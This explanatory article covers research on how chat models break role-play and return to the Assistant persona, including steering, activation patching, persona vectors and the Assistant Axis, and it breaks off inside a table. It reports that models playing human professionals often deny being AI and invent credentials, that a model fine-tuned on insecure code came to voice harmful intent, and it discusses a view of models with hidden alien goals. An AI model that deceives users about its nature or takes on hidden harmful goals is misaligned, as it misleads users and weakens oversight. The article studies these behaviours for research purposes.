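# How chat models break out of role-play and return to the Assistant persona

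## The Assistant, adopted characters and how researchers look inside a model

A chat model is a large language model, a program that predicts text, which its developer has trained further to converse as a helpful AI. That helpful AI is itself a kind of character, which researchers call the Assistant, and the model plays it unless instructed otherwise. Users can ask for another character, such as a detective or a dead philosopher, and most chat models will adopt it. Sometimes the model then drops that character mid-conversation and returns to the Assistant, to turn down a request or to say that it is an AI. Most of what researchers know about what happens inside the model during this return comes from experiments in 2025 and 2026 on models whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, anyone can download.

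Suppose a user asks a model to play the captain of a cargo ship and then asks him three questions. The first is about the weather, and the model answers as the captain. The second is whether he is an AI. The model may stay in character as a captain who has never heard the term, or it may drop the role and explain that it is a language model. The third is how to treat a sick sailor, worded in a way that invites dangerous advice. The model may give that advice as the captain, refuse as the captain, or return to the Assistant persona and decline. Only the last two questions give the model a reason to break character, the second because it is about what is speaking and the third because the answer could harm someone.

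### From predicting text to playing one part

Developers train these models in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model receives text cut into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and learns to estimate how likely each possible next token is. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) writes this as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). To produce a reply, software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

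The training text comes from many kinds of people writing online, including novelists, engineers, trolls and nurses, and predicting it well requires keeping track of who is talking. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A plausible next sentence depends on what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, had already argued more generally that a model trained only on text can infer properties of the agent likely to have written a passage, and that those inferred properties then shape what the model writes next.

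A base model, which has only been through pre-training, has no default speaker. It continues whatever text it is given, whether a ship's log or a forum argument. Developers can get a crude assistant from it by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and a helpful AI, because the most likely continuation is then a helpful reply. Post-training makes the assistant the default speaker. Developers train the model on many such dialogues, adjusting its weights to make accurate, considerate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes pre-training as assembling an enormous cast of characters and post-training as putting one of them center stage.

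### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah turned this picture into an explicit hypothesis in February 2026. A forum edition of their post, *the persona selection model*, sets it out in four steps. Pre-training gives the model a distribution over personas, including many rival guesses about what the Assistant is like. Each post-training example, an input x with an approved reply y, then counts as evidence: guesses under which the Assistant would answer x with y gain weight, and the others lose it. In the form of Bayes' rule,

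p(persona | x, y) ∝ p(y | x, persona) · p(persona).

The result is still a distribution over versions of the Assistant, so the conversation can shift which one appears. Predicting an AI assistant's behaviour means asking what the Assistant, as the model represents it, would do.

The hypothesis is compatible with post-training teaching new skills, the Assistant varying from one context to another, and the model sometimes portraying it badly or ceasing to portray anyone. For instance, some assistants asked to repeat one word endlessly eventually produce text resembling raw training data. Marks and colleagues classify this as "breaking character", though it differs from a role-played captain giving way to the Assistant.

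They also claim no originality. Besides Andreas and Shanahan, they credit two essays. *Simulators*, published in 2022 by the writer janus, separates the simulator from the characters it simulates, as one might separate the laws of physics from the objects that follow them. *the void*, published in 2025 by the blogger nostalgebraist, is about how little the early training text specified what an AI assistant is like. Its readers disagreed about how much that matters. One held that post-training overrides whatever pre-training suggested. Another answered that many possible characters behave identically during post-training, so earlier text may still decide which of them the model ends up with.

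Internal components that researchers identify in a base model usually carry over to its chat version, and *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that base models encode emotion as detectably as their chat versions do. But Marks and colleagues cite work in which a small share of components, under 1% in one setting, appeared only after post-training. These often related to refusal or to the markers that divide a dialogue into turns. The refusal components matter for role-play because refusing is one of the two things a model does when it returns to the Assistant persona.

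Other evidence comes from the unexpected ways models generalise from fine-tuning. Researchers who fine-tuned a model to write insecure code found that it began to express a wish to harm people, as if training had selected a malicious character rather than just a bad habit. One commenter on the forum edition of the post objected that supporters could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most insecure code comes from ignorance, the commenter argued, so a model that learns to write it ought to stay good-natured. One of the post's writers replied that the training examples looked egregious, not careless, and pointed to a model that learned archaic bird names and then answered as if it were the nineteenth century. The commenter granted that the bird result was harder to explain away. The objection is still a good reason to ask for predictions made in advance, which the post mostly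 lacks.

Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything outside the Assistant has agency, meaning roughly preferences about the future and behaviour that pursues them. The "shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction, is at one extreme. It holds that the underlying model has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. The view at the other extreme is that the model resembles an operating system, which runs the simulation but has no goals of its own. Shanahan and his co-authors took a position near this one in 2023, writing that with a dialogue agent "it is role-play all the way down". The "router" view falls between the two and holds that post-training builds a simple mechanism that picks which persona speaks. There may also be an "actor", a further human-like persona that plays the Assistant.

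One experiment shows why the matter is hard to settle. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task it tends to prefer and a harmful one. The model completed the message with the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the outcome that led to the harmful task 1% of the time, even though it was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's. Across many variants of the test, the base model typically split about evenly between the two outcomes. Either a shoggoth with preferences or Assistant traits leaking into everything the model writes would explain this. If the traits do leak, they presumably leak into the captain too. A router would instead suggest a switch that turns the captain off.

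### Tokens, layers and turns

To test such ideas, researchers have to read the model's internal states. A model processes each token through a stack of layers, 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, two models that researchers often use. At every layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, which later layers read and add to. In one model with 7 billion weights, this list has 3,584 numbers. It represents many things at once, including grammar, topic, tone and, apparently, who is speaking.

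The chat template is the formatting that turns a conversation into one stretch of text. It puts a marker before each turn to show whether the user or the assistant is speaking, and many templates add a system message at the top for standing instructions. An instruction such as "You are a ship's captain" would normally go there. Some models, including Gemma-3-27B, have no slot for a system message, so *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) had to put Gemma's persona instruction in the user's message. In both cases, the template still labels the captain's turns as the assistant's.

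The assistant-start tokens, which open this turn, are a convenient place to look because by then the model has processed the whole request but written none of its answer. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), for example, used the 2,560 numbers that a model held at the line break just after the assistant marker to choose which persona should reply.

### Directions, and what one can do with them

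People can rarely interpret individual numbers in a hidden state, so researchers look for directions, which are patterns across all the numbers that track a single property. To find one, they usually record hidden states while the model answers a set of questions as the Assistant, and again while it answers the same questions as the captain. They then average each set and subtract the captain's average from the Assistant's. This mostly cancels whatever the two sets share, such as the subject matter, and leaves a direction that points from the captain towards the Assistant.

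Suppose each state is just two numbers, with the Assistant's average at (3, 1) and the captain's at (1, 2). The direction from the captain to the Assistant is the difference, (2, −1). Projection measures how far a new state lies along this direction. To calculate it, we multiply the matching entries, add the products and divide by the direction's length, √5. The captain's average scores 0 and the Assistant's about 2.24. A state of (2, 1), recorded just after the user asks the captain whether he is an AI, scores about 1.34, so it has moved more than halfway to the Assistant.

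Reading a projection doesn't change anything in the model, but researchers can also steer the model by adding the direction to its hidden states while it runs, then see what it writes. Adding (2, −1) to the captain's (1, 2) gives (3, 1), the Assistant's average. They can also remove a projection by subtracting the part of the state that lies along the direction. This turns (2, 1) into (0.8, 1.6), which has a score of zero. The captain's score is also zero in this toy case, but in a real model zero may not be any character's score. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) states the general expectation that adding a direction should amplify a behaviour and projecting it out should suppress it.

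Research on role-play often uses three kinds of direction: the Assistant Axis, which runs from the average adopted character to the default Assistant; persona vectors, which track single traits such as sycophancy; and the refusal direction. All three are computed from averages, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works worse when the individual differences being averaged point in different directions. For example, if a pirate and a schoolteacher differ from the Assistant in different ways, the average of those differences may not describe either character.

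Researchers can also replace a state outright, a technique called activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which researchers run a model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal states. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite some of the states with the saved ones, and check whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, a shift locates the part of the model that handles the landmark rather than those that handle English or geography.

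Copying internal states from a run that shows a behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether those states are sufficient to produce it. Copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour needs them, but a negative result can mislead because other parts of the model can compensate for the change. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components compensated for about 70% of the effect that researchers had knocked out.

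A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers can use without choosing a contrast in advance. It learns to rebuild each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. These features are often interpretable. Marks and colleagues describe features for secrecy and sarcasm that are active on text in which humans show those traits, and that make the Assistant secretive or sarcastic when researchers inject them. An active feature shows what the hidden state contains, but researchers need to inject it to show that it can change what the model writes.

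### Three kinds of evidence

A correlate of a behaviour is something that rises and falls with it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had models answer an innocuous question in one of 275 roles, measured how far the answer lay from the Assistant, and then made a harmful request. Models gave harmful replies more often when the first answer lay farther from the Assistant, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. But distance alone can't be the whole explanation, because the angel and demon roles lay about equally far from the Assistant and the demon role produced more harmful replies.

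A cause is sufficient if introducing it produces the behaviour. Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and asked its name. Without steering, it replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Steering was therefore sufficient to replace the Assistant, but this result doesn't establish whether anything similar occurs when a model slips into a role unaided.

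The natural cause of a behavior is what produces it when nobody intervenes, and it can differ greatly from a cause that is sufficient to produce it. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered one model to turn verbs into the past tense and another to translate English into Spanish. Both interventions worked, but the vectors they added were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical change in the hidden state when the model did the task from proper examples. Vectors of natural size had little effect. Copying in the natural state at that one layer had less than 2% of the effect of copying it in at all the remaining layers.

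The same researchers also built a case where the model does compute from the inner state. They fine-tuned a model to track a position in a puzzle and write down each position as it went. Then they altered the hidden state at one written position without changing the visible text. In two versions of the puzzle, the model's next step followed the altered position 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for comparable edits in random directions. When they changed the upcoming move, the answer changed to match. Few experiments on personas have a test this clean, because nobody can write down the rule by which a character such as a captain should become the Assistant.

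Oversized pushes can also set off dormant pathways in a model. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) showed that common interventions drive hidden states outside their normal range, where this can happen. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four models and found that automated searches for a causal direction readily exploited them. In unmodified models from two older families, GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of using such a pathway. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one restricted kind of search on a grammar task. Liu and Chen treat those cases as candidates, and their test misses pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range, so the low figures don't rule out the problem.

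According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), strong evidence would be a pattern across several interventions, not one success.

If an internal state causes a behaviour, restoring the state should restore the behaviour and removing it should stop the behaviour, including in new examples. For the captain, researchers would look for a state that differs between runs where the model stays in character and runs where it drops the character. Copying that state at its natural size into a run where the model stays in character should make it drop the captain, and removing the state from a run where the model drops the captain should keep it in character. The same should hold for the pirate and the schoolteacher.

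## What counts as breaking character

A model breaks character when it has been speaking as an adopted character and then speaks as the Assistant. Refusing at the outset to play a ship's captain doesn't count, because the model never adopted the character. Turning a stern captain into a giggling pirate doesn't count either, because the model has only switched to another character. The simplest sign of a break is that "I" stops referring to the captain and starts referring to an AI.

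Often there is no such sign, and a reader has to judge from the content. A sentence probably belongs to the Assistant if the Assistant would have a reason to say it and the captain, given what he knows and wants, would not. For example, "Ask your pharmacist" is probably the Assistant's line, because AI assistants often give that advice and a captain three weeks from land would have little reason to.

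### Five replies from the captain

Suppose the user asks the captain whether he is an AI, or how to treat the sick sailor. People might loosely call any of the following replies breaking character.

The model may stop playing the captain and refuse as the Assistant, writing that it can't recommend the treatment and that a sick person needs a doctor. This is probably what most people picture as breaking character.

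The model may instead refuse in the captain's own voice: "I'll have no man on this ship dosed by guesswork. We turn for port." The user still gets no dangerous advice, but the reasons are ones a captain would give. This isn't breaking character, and some researchers train models to do it.

A model can break character without refusing anything, by saying that it is an AI. For example, a user might ask a captain played by the model whether he is a machine. If the model stops speaking as the captain, explains that it is a language model and offers to continue the story, it has broken character even though it answered the question.

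A model may break character briefly by commenting on the role and then resuming it. For instance, a model playing a ship's captain notes in brackets that ships' doctors once used poisonous remedies, then writes the captain's next line. The note is a short break because it is in the Assistant's voice. A researcher who gives each reply a single label could easily miss it.

Finally, the model may return to the Assistant's manner over several replies while keeping the captain's name. The captain starts to number his points, balance every opinion and end with an offer of further help. This is the reverse of what researchers call "persona drift", the gradual movement away from the Assistant. The change counts as a break once the captain's knowledge and aims no longer affect what the model writes, but that doesn't happen at a sharp point.

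| What the model does | Does it refuse? | Does it say it is an AI? | Who is speaking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses as the Assistant | Yes | Sometimes | The Assistant |
| Refuses in the captain's voice | Yes | No | The captain |
| Says it is an AI without refusing | No | Yes | The Assistant |
| Comments on the role, then resumes it | Usually not | Sometimes | The Assistant briefly, then the captain |
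| Fades but keeps the name | No | No | More and more the Assistant |

### Hard cases

A user might tell a model playing a ship's captain about a bereavement and get a warm, patient reply. The Assistant would reply this way, but a captain can be kind too, so kindness alone doesn't show that the model has broken character. One test is whether the same words would suit a pirate or a schoolteacher equally well. If they would, nothing in them is specific to the captain, and they are probably the Assistant's. If the captain talks about the men he has buried at sea, the model is still in character. The test is imperfect, since a badly written captain would fail it even if the model had never moved towards the Assistant.

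A character who is itself an AI causes the opposite problem. A ship's computer that says "I am an AI" is still in character. To break character, the model would have to say something true of the Assistant and false of the computer, such as the name of the company that trained the model. The debugger in the previous section, which gave its name as Qwen, is less clear. A debugger need not be human, so the model could be both Qwen and a debugger. Only the steered reply, in which the model answered as Alex Carter, committed it to a character who couldn't also be Qwen.

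Many commercial roles are like the debugger. The Assistant can work as a maths tutor or shopping helper under its own identity, so there may be no character to break. The definition works best for characters whose biography conflicts with being an AI, such as the captain.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

Developers have written rules on when a model should step out of a role. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and it announced a reorganised version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new text calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), and it drops most of the old rules about style. There is therefore less written guidance on the manner a model would return to as a role like the captain fades.

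Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. Instructions override one another in basically the same order. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 edition, is therefore probably still a fair guide to what the company wants in its treatment of roles.

In that edition, "assistant" means whatever the user or developer interacts with and is nearly synonymous with "model", so the captain is only a role the assistant plays. Playing a role can change the assistant's default behavior. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing. But a role can't change the fixed rules. OpenAI tells the model not to let lower-ranking text alter how it interprets higher-ranking principles, and its examples of such text include a message that "tries to confuse the assistant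 into role-playing a different persona".

A model can follow this rule without dropping the role. OpenAI gives the example of a maths tutor told to give only hints. When the student demands the full solution, the model's approved reply is to invite the student to help set up the equation. In another example, a recipe app's agent answers a question about sports news by saying that its expertise is in cooking. In both cases the model refuses in the voice of the role, without mentioning an AI. But the Assistant can work as a tutor or recipe agent while still being itself, so these examples are weak evidence of what OpenAI wants from a model playing a captain.

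OpenAI doesn't count a made-up statement as lying if the user has no reasonable expectation of truth, as it explains in a note beside an example in which the model makes up economic figures. A user who invented the captain has no such expectation when the captain talks about his childhood in Bristol. OpenAI also lets the model answer "How are you?" naturally, as long as the answer isn't meant or likely to make the user think the model is human.

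Anthropic generally relies more on judgement than OpenAI does. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic hopes that Claude will usually understand its situation well enough to construct any rules it needs, but the company still prohibits some actions outright. Mowshowitz draws the same contrast, associating OpenAI with rules of action and Anthropic with character and virtue. However, Anthropic's rule on admitting to being an AI is blunter than OpenAI's. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary on the document, quotes the rule that Claude must never deceive people into thinking they are talking with a person, and must "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know", even while playing an AI with another name.

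In most conversations, the two standards call for much the same response. If a user who wrote the captain has another sailor accuse the captain of being a machine, the accusation is part of the role-play, and the model can scoff at it in character. If someone meets the captain on a company's website and wants to know whether a person is typing, both standards require the model to tell the truth.

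Anthropic's rule and OpenAI's test could give different answers for a user who created the captain, has talked to him every night for a month and now half wonders what he is. Under Anthropic's rule, all that matters is whether the user asks sincerely. OpenAI's test requires someone to judge whether people can reasonably expect the truth from a character they made up. OpenAI would probably want an honest answer here too, but its test makes that less explicit.

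The model could satisfy both standards with a one-sentence aside and then go back to playing the captain. A model playing a ship's computer could satisfy Anthropic's rule without leaving character.

*Disclosure By Design* (2026) makes a similar compromise. It defines a class of direct questions, such as "Are you an AI?", whose answer establishes the model's identity without further inference. Its guidance is meant to preserve immersive role-play while giving users a reliable way to find out what they are talking to.

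Written rules are only targets, of course. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition that its production models didn't yet fully reflect the Spec.

### How often models admit to being an AI

In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) measured what happens when users ask less direct questions, using 16 open-weight models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. A system message told each model that it was a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small-business owner or a classical musician, with corresponding human experience. Two control conditions used an empty system message and a system message describing an AI assistant.

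Every conversation contained the same four questions in the same order: how the speaker had acquired its knowledge, how it reasoned, what its limits were, and how it could justify relying on its own thinking. The speaker could answer all four without saying whether it was an AI. Diep ran 50 conversations for each model in each condition, which gave 19,200 answers, and had another language model judge whether the speaker acknowledged being an AI in each answer.

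In the control conditions, models acknowledged being an AI in 99.8% and 99.9% of answers. When told to play a human professional, they did so in only 36.2%. The rate was 60.1% for the financial adviser, 34.3% for the business owner, 26.5% for the musician and 24.0% for the neurosurgeon. One model playing the neurosurgeon described going to medical school, completing a six-year residency and performing thousands of operations.

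Models playing the neurosurgeon disclosed being an AI more often after the first question. They did so in only 3.8% of their first answers, compared with 35.4% for the financial adviser. Their overall average was 24.0%, so the other three answers must have averaged about 31%. The later questions may have been harder to answer as a surgeon, or models may have become less likely to stay in character as the conversation went on. Diep asked the questions in the same order every time and so couldn't separate these explanations.

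Average disclosure under the professional personas ranged from 2.8% for one model to 74.2% for another, and model size explained little of the difference. Diep's statistical fit improved by 0.380 on an adjusted measure of explained variation when it included which model gave each answer, but by 0.012 when it included only the model's size. How developers built or trained each model presumably matters, but the comparison doesn't identify which differences are responsible.

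The models could disclose more often than they did. In a second experiment, Diep kept the neurosurgeon role and changed one phrase at a time. The models disclosed in 22.7% of answers with the original wording, and in only 26.2% with a general instruction to prioritise honesty. Specific permission to answer honestly about their true nature raised the rate to 66.6%. With that permission, disclosure rose by more than ten percentage points in 12 of the 16 models, but the changes ranged from a fall of 8.0 points to a rise of 89.5.

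Telling the model that it was *roleplaying* as a neurosurgeon lowered disclosure to 12.4%. A model that treats the biography as agreed fiction would be expected to behave this way. But the label was in the system message, which the user of a real product may never see, and that user would have every reason to expect the truth about the model's medical training. A model that claimed to have completed a residency would fail OpenAI's test and break the first half of Anthropic's rule, which is about letting people think that they are talking with a person.

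These percentages may not apply to other characters or products. Diep tested only one wording per profession, describing the neurosurgeon as renowned, with 25 years of experience, and the adviser only as having helped hundreds of clients. The difference between them could therefore be due to the strength of the biography rather than the profession. None of the 16 models came from Anthropic. However, the judge agreed with Diep's own labels on 94.9% of a sample of 177 answers.

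Disclosure is also not quite the same as breaking character. Diep's judge counted an answer as a disclosure even if the model went on speaking as the surgeon. A reply in which the model mentioned its training data and then resumed the role therefore got the same label as one in which it dropped the role altogether. If the model gradually slipped into the Assistant's manner without mentioning AI, the judge labelled the reply as non-disclosure.

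### How well models play villains

Playing a villain is a different test of whether a model stays in character, because villains' aims conflict with what developers train the Assistant to be. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 800 characters from existing fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels: paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. They told each model that it was an expert actor, gave it a character profile and a scene, and had it continue the story. A judge model then listed every inconsistency with the character's traits and rated its severity from 1 to 5.

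The score for a performance is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T,

where D is the sum of the severity grades, Dₘ is the worst single grade and T is the number of turns the character speaks. The last term compensates for the extra chances to slip in a longer scene. A captain who speaks four times with one lapse of severity 3 and one of severity 1 scores 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 3.3.

Average scores fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop, 0.43, was between flawed but good characters and selfish ones, and outright malice lowered scores by only another 0.09. The same pattern appeared whether the prompt told the model that it *was* the character or that it was *playing* the character. Letting models reason before they answered didn't help. Villains scored 2.57 with reasoning and 2.59 without.

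One scene involved Maeve and Erawan, two scheming rulers from a fantasy series. GLM-4.6, which ranked first of 18 models on villains, wrote it as a tense battle of wits. Claude Opus 4.1, in its reasoning mode, wrote a shouting match in which Maeve hurled insults and Erawan made physical threats. The judge deducted 8 points from the first version and 16 from the second, which was more openly aggressive but lacked the characters' cunning.

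Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which they think discourages deceit more strongly than plain aggression. Some of their evidence supports this. Among villains, the traits that drew the heaviest penalties included hypocritical (3.55) and deceitful (3.54), and Claude models ranked lower on villains than on general conversation. But villains whom annotators also labelled loyal drew an average penalty of 3.74, higher than either, and developers hardly train models to avoid loyalty. Scheming may also be harder to write than kindness. A direct test would compare versions of one model with and without safety training, but the benchmark compares different companies' finished products.

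The shouting match doesn't meet the definition of breaking character either. Maeve stopped behaving like herself, but she didn't start behaving like the Assistant, which doesn't usually snarl and threaten people. A low fidelity score shows that a performance moved away from the character, but not what it moved towards. If Maeve had become fair-minded and offered Erawan a list of options, the same score would have reflected a fade towards the Assistant.

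### Why counting refusals isn't enough

Counting refusals is a poor way to count breaks, although refusals are easy to count and safety researchers often want to know about them anyway. Suppose there are 100 conversations with the captain, 20 for each of the five cases, and that the asides contain no refusals and the fades go far enough to count as breaks. A perfect refusal detector would flag 40 conversations, but in half of those the captain himself refused, so there was no break. The detector would also find only 20 of the 80 real breaks, because it would miss the admissions of being an AI, the asides and the fades. The equal shares are only for illustration, since nobody knows the true proportions.

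In Diep's experiment, a count of refusals would miss nearly all the variation between 24.0% and 99.9%, because a question about where a surgeon learned medicine is harmless and a model has no need to refuse it. Refusals and breaks could also differ if a developer trained the captain to turn down dangerous requests in character. The number of breaks might then fall sharply while the number of refusals stayed the same.

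The same confusion can spoil an experiment on the model's internal states. If researchers alter a hidden state and the captain stops refusing, the change may have kept the Assistant from returning, or the Assistant may have returned and complied. To tell these apart, researchers have to record separately who is speaking, whether the model refuses, and whether it admits to being an AI. Asides require a label for each sentence, and fades require a comparison with earlier replies. Some researchers have a judge model sort answers into three grades of role-playing, which at least allows for a captain who is only partly in character.

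## Measuring how far a model is from the Assistant

Labels are based on a reply's text, which may reveal little about how close a model playing a captain is to dropping the role. The model's hidden states may reveal more. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues proposed the Assistant Axis, which turns the internal state behind a reply into one number for how Assistant-like that state was. They adapted it from persona vectors, a simpler tool that measures one trait at a time.

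### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and other researchers have since reused the method with small changes. To build a vector for a trait such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, researchers first write a pair of instructions, one telling the model to flatter the user and one telling it to be frank. They then ask the model the same questions under each instruction. The original method used five such pairs and 20 questions, which makes 100 responses of each kind, according to *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026). A language model can write the instructions, and it doesn't seem to matter much which one does. *PERSONA* (2026) found that the vectors still worked when small open models wrote the instructions.

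A model told to flatter doesn't always do so, so a judge model scores each response from 0 to 100 on how well it shows the requested trait and, separately, on coherence. *Persona Matters* (2026) kept only responses that scored at least 50 on both scales. Without a filter, the flattering responses would include some frank ones, which would make the contrast less clear.

The researchers then record the hidden state at one layer for every token of a response and average them, so that a reply of 300 tokens becomes a single list of numbers. Averaging these lists over all the flattering responses gives h̄⁺, and averaging them over the frank ones gives h̄⁻. The persona vector is the difference,

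v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻.

The subtraction cancels what the two sets of responses have in common, as *SYNC* (2026) notes.

Researchers still have to decide which tokens to record. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) recorded the last token of the prompt, the first token of the reply and the average over the whole reply, then used the last prompt token in their experiments. For the captain, a reading from the end of the prompt would describe his state just before he answers, while the average would describe the answer.

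A persona vector's direction also depends on the layer it comes from. Izawa and colleagues compared vectors from successive layers and found that the direction changed sharply at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, then stayed nearly constant. In each model, they traced much of the change to three attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Because of this change, a direction from an early layer may be a poor guide to later ones.

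Researchers check a persona vector, such as one for sycophancy, by steering the model with it and seeing whether the trait increases. The steering has to be moderate, because Izawa and colleagues found that the text became incoherent as they steered more strongly. This happened at lower strengths when they amplified an extreme trait than when they suppressed one. Standard tests can miss this loss of coherence. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.5% for five of the six traits, even at strengths where the model no longer wrote coherent text.

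### From traits to characters

Lu and colleagues started from whole characters because a list of a character's traits might leave out what defines it. With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, they drew up 275 roles, from gamer and consultant to oracle and hive, with five system messages for each. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work. Combining every message with every question gave 1,200 responses per role, or 330,000 for each of three models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

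To collect the Assistant's own answers as well, they asked each model the same 240 questions under four system messages that told it to behave normally, and once with no system message. This gave another 1,200 responses per model.

A judge model then sorted the role responses into three groups. In a *fully role-playing* response, the model takes on the role and never mentions being an AI. In a *somewhat role-playing* response, it still says it is an AI but shows some of the role's attributes. In a *no role-playing* response, it refuses or doesn't take on the role. Lu and colleagues averaged the hidden states of the first two groups separately, so a role such as robot could produce two vectors. After discarding groups with too few responses, they had 377 vectors for Llama, 448 for Gemma and 463 for Qwen.

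The judge's instructions left one of the hard cases unclear. They reserved the lowest grade for clear refusals, so the judge might have graded a captain's refusal in his own voice as no role-playing. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the procedure and told their judge to count such a reply as full role-playing. The questions were mostly harmless, so the ambiguity probably affected few responses.

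### The main line of variation

Lu and colleagues applied principal component analysis to each model's several hundred role vectors to look for the main ways in which characters differ. If each vector is a dot in space, the first component is the straight line along which the dots spread out most. The second is the line at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining spread, and so on.

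Four components accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. But in 18,777 ordinary Assistant responses, all the components together explained only between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variation in the hidden states. The rest presumably reflects things like subject matter and grammar.

The first component had bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. Each model has its own internal coordinates, so Lu and colleagues couldn't compare this direction between models directly. They instead compared the roles' positions along it. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models, so a role near the ghost end in one model was nearly always near that end in the others. The later components matched less well. On the second, the correlation between Qwen and Llama was 0.89, but Gemma's correlation with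 either was below 0.61.

Lu and colleagues then measured where the default Assistant fell among the roles on each component, using a scale with the two most extreme roles at 0 and 1. The Assistant stood out on the first component, where it was only 0.03 from one end. It looked fairly ordinary on the next nine, where it was always at least 0.27 from either end.

It would have been natural to make the first component the measure of distance from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues chose a more direct definition. At each layer, they took the average hidden state of the default Assistant and subtracted the average of all the fully role-playing vectors:

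Assistant Axis = (mean of the default Assistant) − (mean of the fully role-playing vectors).

This is the persona-vector recipe again, with the Assistant on one side and the average character on the other.

The cosine similarity between the axis and the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer in all three models. Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, so a value above 0.71 means an angle of less than 45 degrees. That is close for directions made up of several thousand numbers, because unrelated ones are almost always near right angles. Zhong and Li compared random directions with meaningful ones in two smaller models, and every cosine similarity was between -0.045 and 0.045.

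Still, the difference of averages and the first principal component are separate directions, and which one is used can matter. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what in a language model might count as an individual mind, describes the axis as the first principal component. That would be wrong for Llama 3.1 70B, where the first component didn't clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest and the default Assistant didn't sit at either end. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of averages for this reason.

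### Reading a score

Suppose again that a hidden state has only two numbers, with the default Assistant's average at (4, 1) and the average role at (1, 3). The axis is

(4, 1) − (1, 3) = (3, −2).

Its length is √(3² + 2²) = √13, or about 3.61. Dividing by this gives an axis of length one, about (0.83, −0.55). The Assistant's average then scores (4 × 3 − 1 × 2) / √13 ≈ 2.77, and the average role scores (1 × 3 − 3 × 2) / √13 ≈ −0.83.

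Suppose the captain's replies about the weather average (0, 4). They score −8/√13, or about −2.22, so he is farther from the Assistant than the average character is.

A score of zero has no special meaning here. The halfway point between the two averages is 0.97, so a reply can have a positive score and still lie closer to the average role. A raw score is useful only when compared with the scores of known Assistant and role-playing replies from the same model and layer.

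Averaging over a reply can also hide a short break. Suppose the captain writes 90 tokens that each score −0.83, with a 10-token aside in the Assistant's voice that scores 2.77. The reply as a whole scores −0.47, a small rise that would be easy to overlook. Scores for individual tokens would show the aside more clearly, but they would probably be noisier.

### Asking a steered model who it is

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis influences which persona answers, as well as tracking it, by steering the models along it and asking them about themselves. They picked 50 roles near the Assistant end, such as lawyer, researcher and the debugger who became Alex Carter, which an AI can fill without pretending to be anyone else. Each role had four system messages and five questions, making 1,000 combinations. The questions asked who the model was, what its name was, where it came from, whether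 it was a large language model and whether it was role-playing. A judge model classified each answer as coming from the Assistant, a human character, a nonhuman character or a speaker in a mystical style.

Unsteered models typically took on the role but still identified as an AI. Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to claim another identity, though the kind of identity varied by model.

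| Model | Without steering | Steered away from the Assistant | Steered to the extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Says it is an AI, sometimes with a name such as Judge LawBot | Mostly nonhuman characters | Theatrical, mystical prose |
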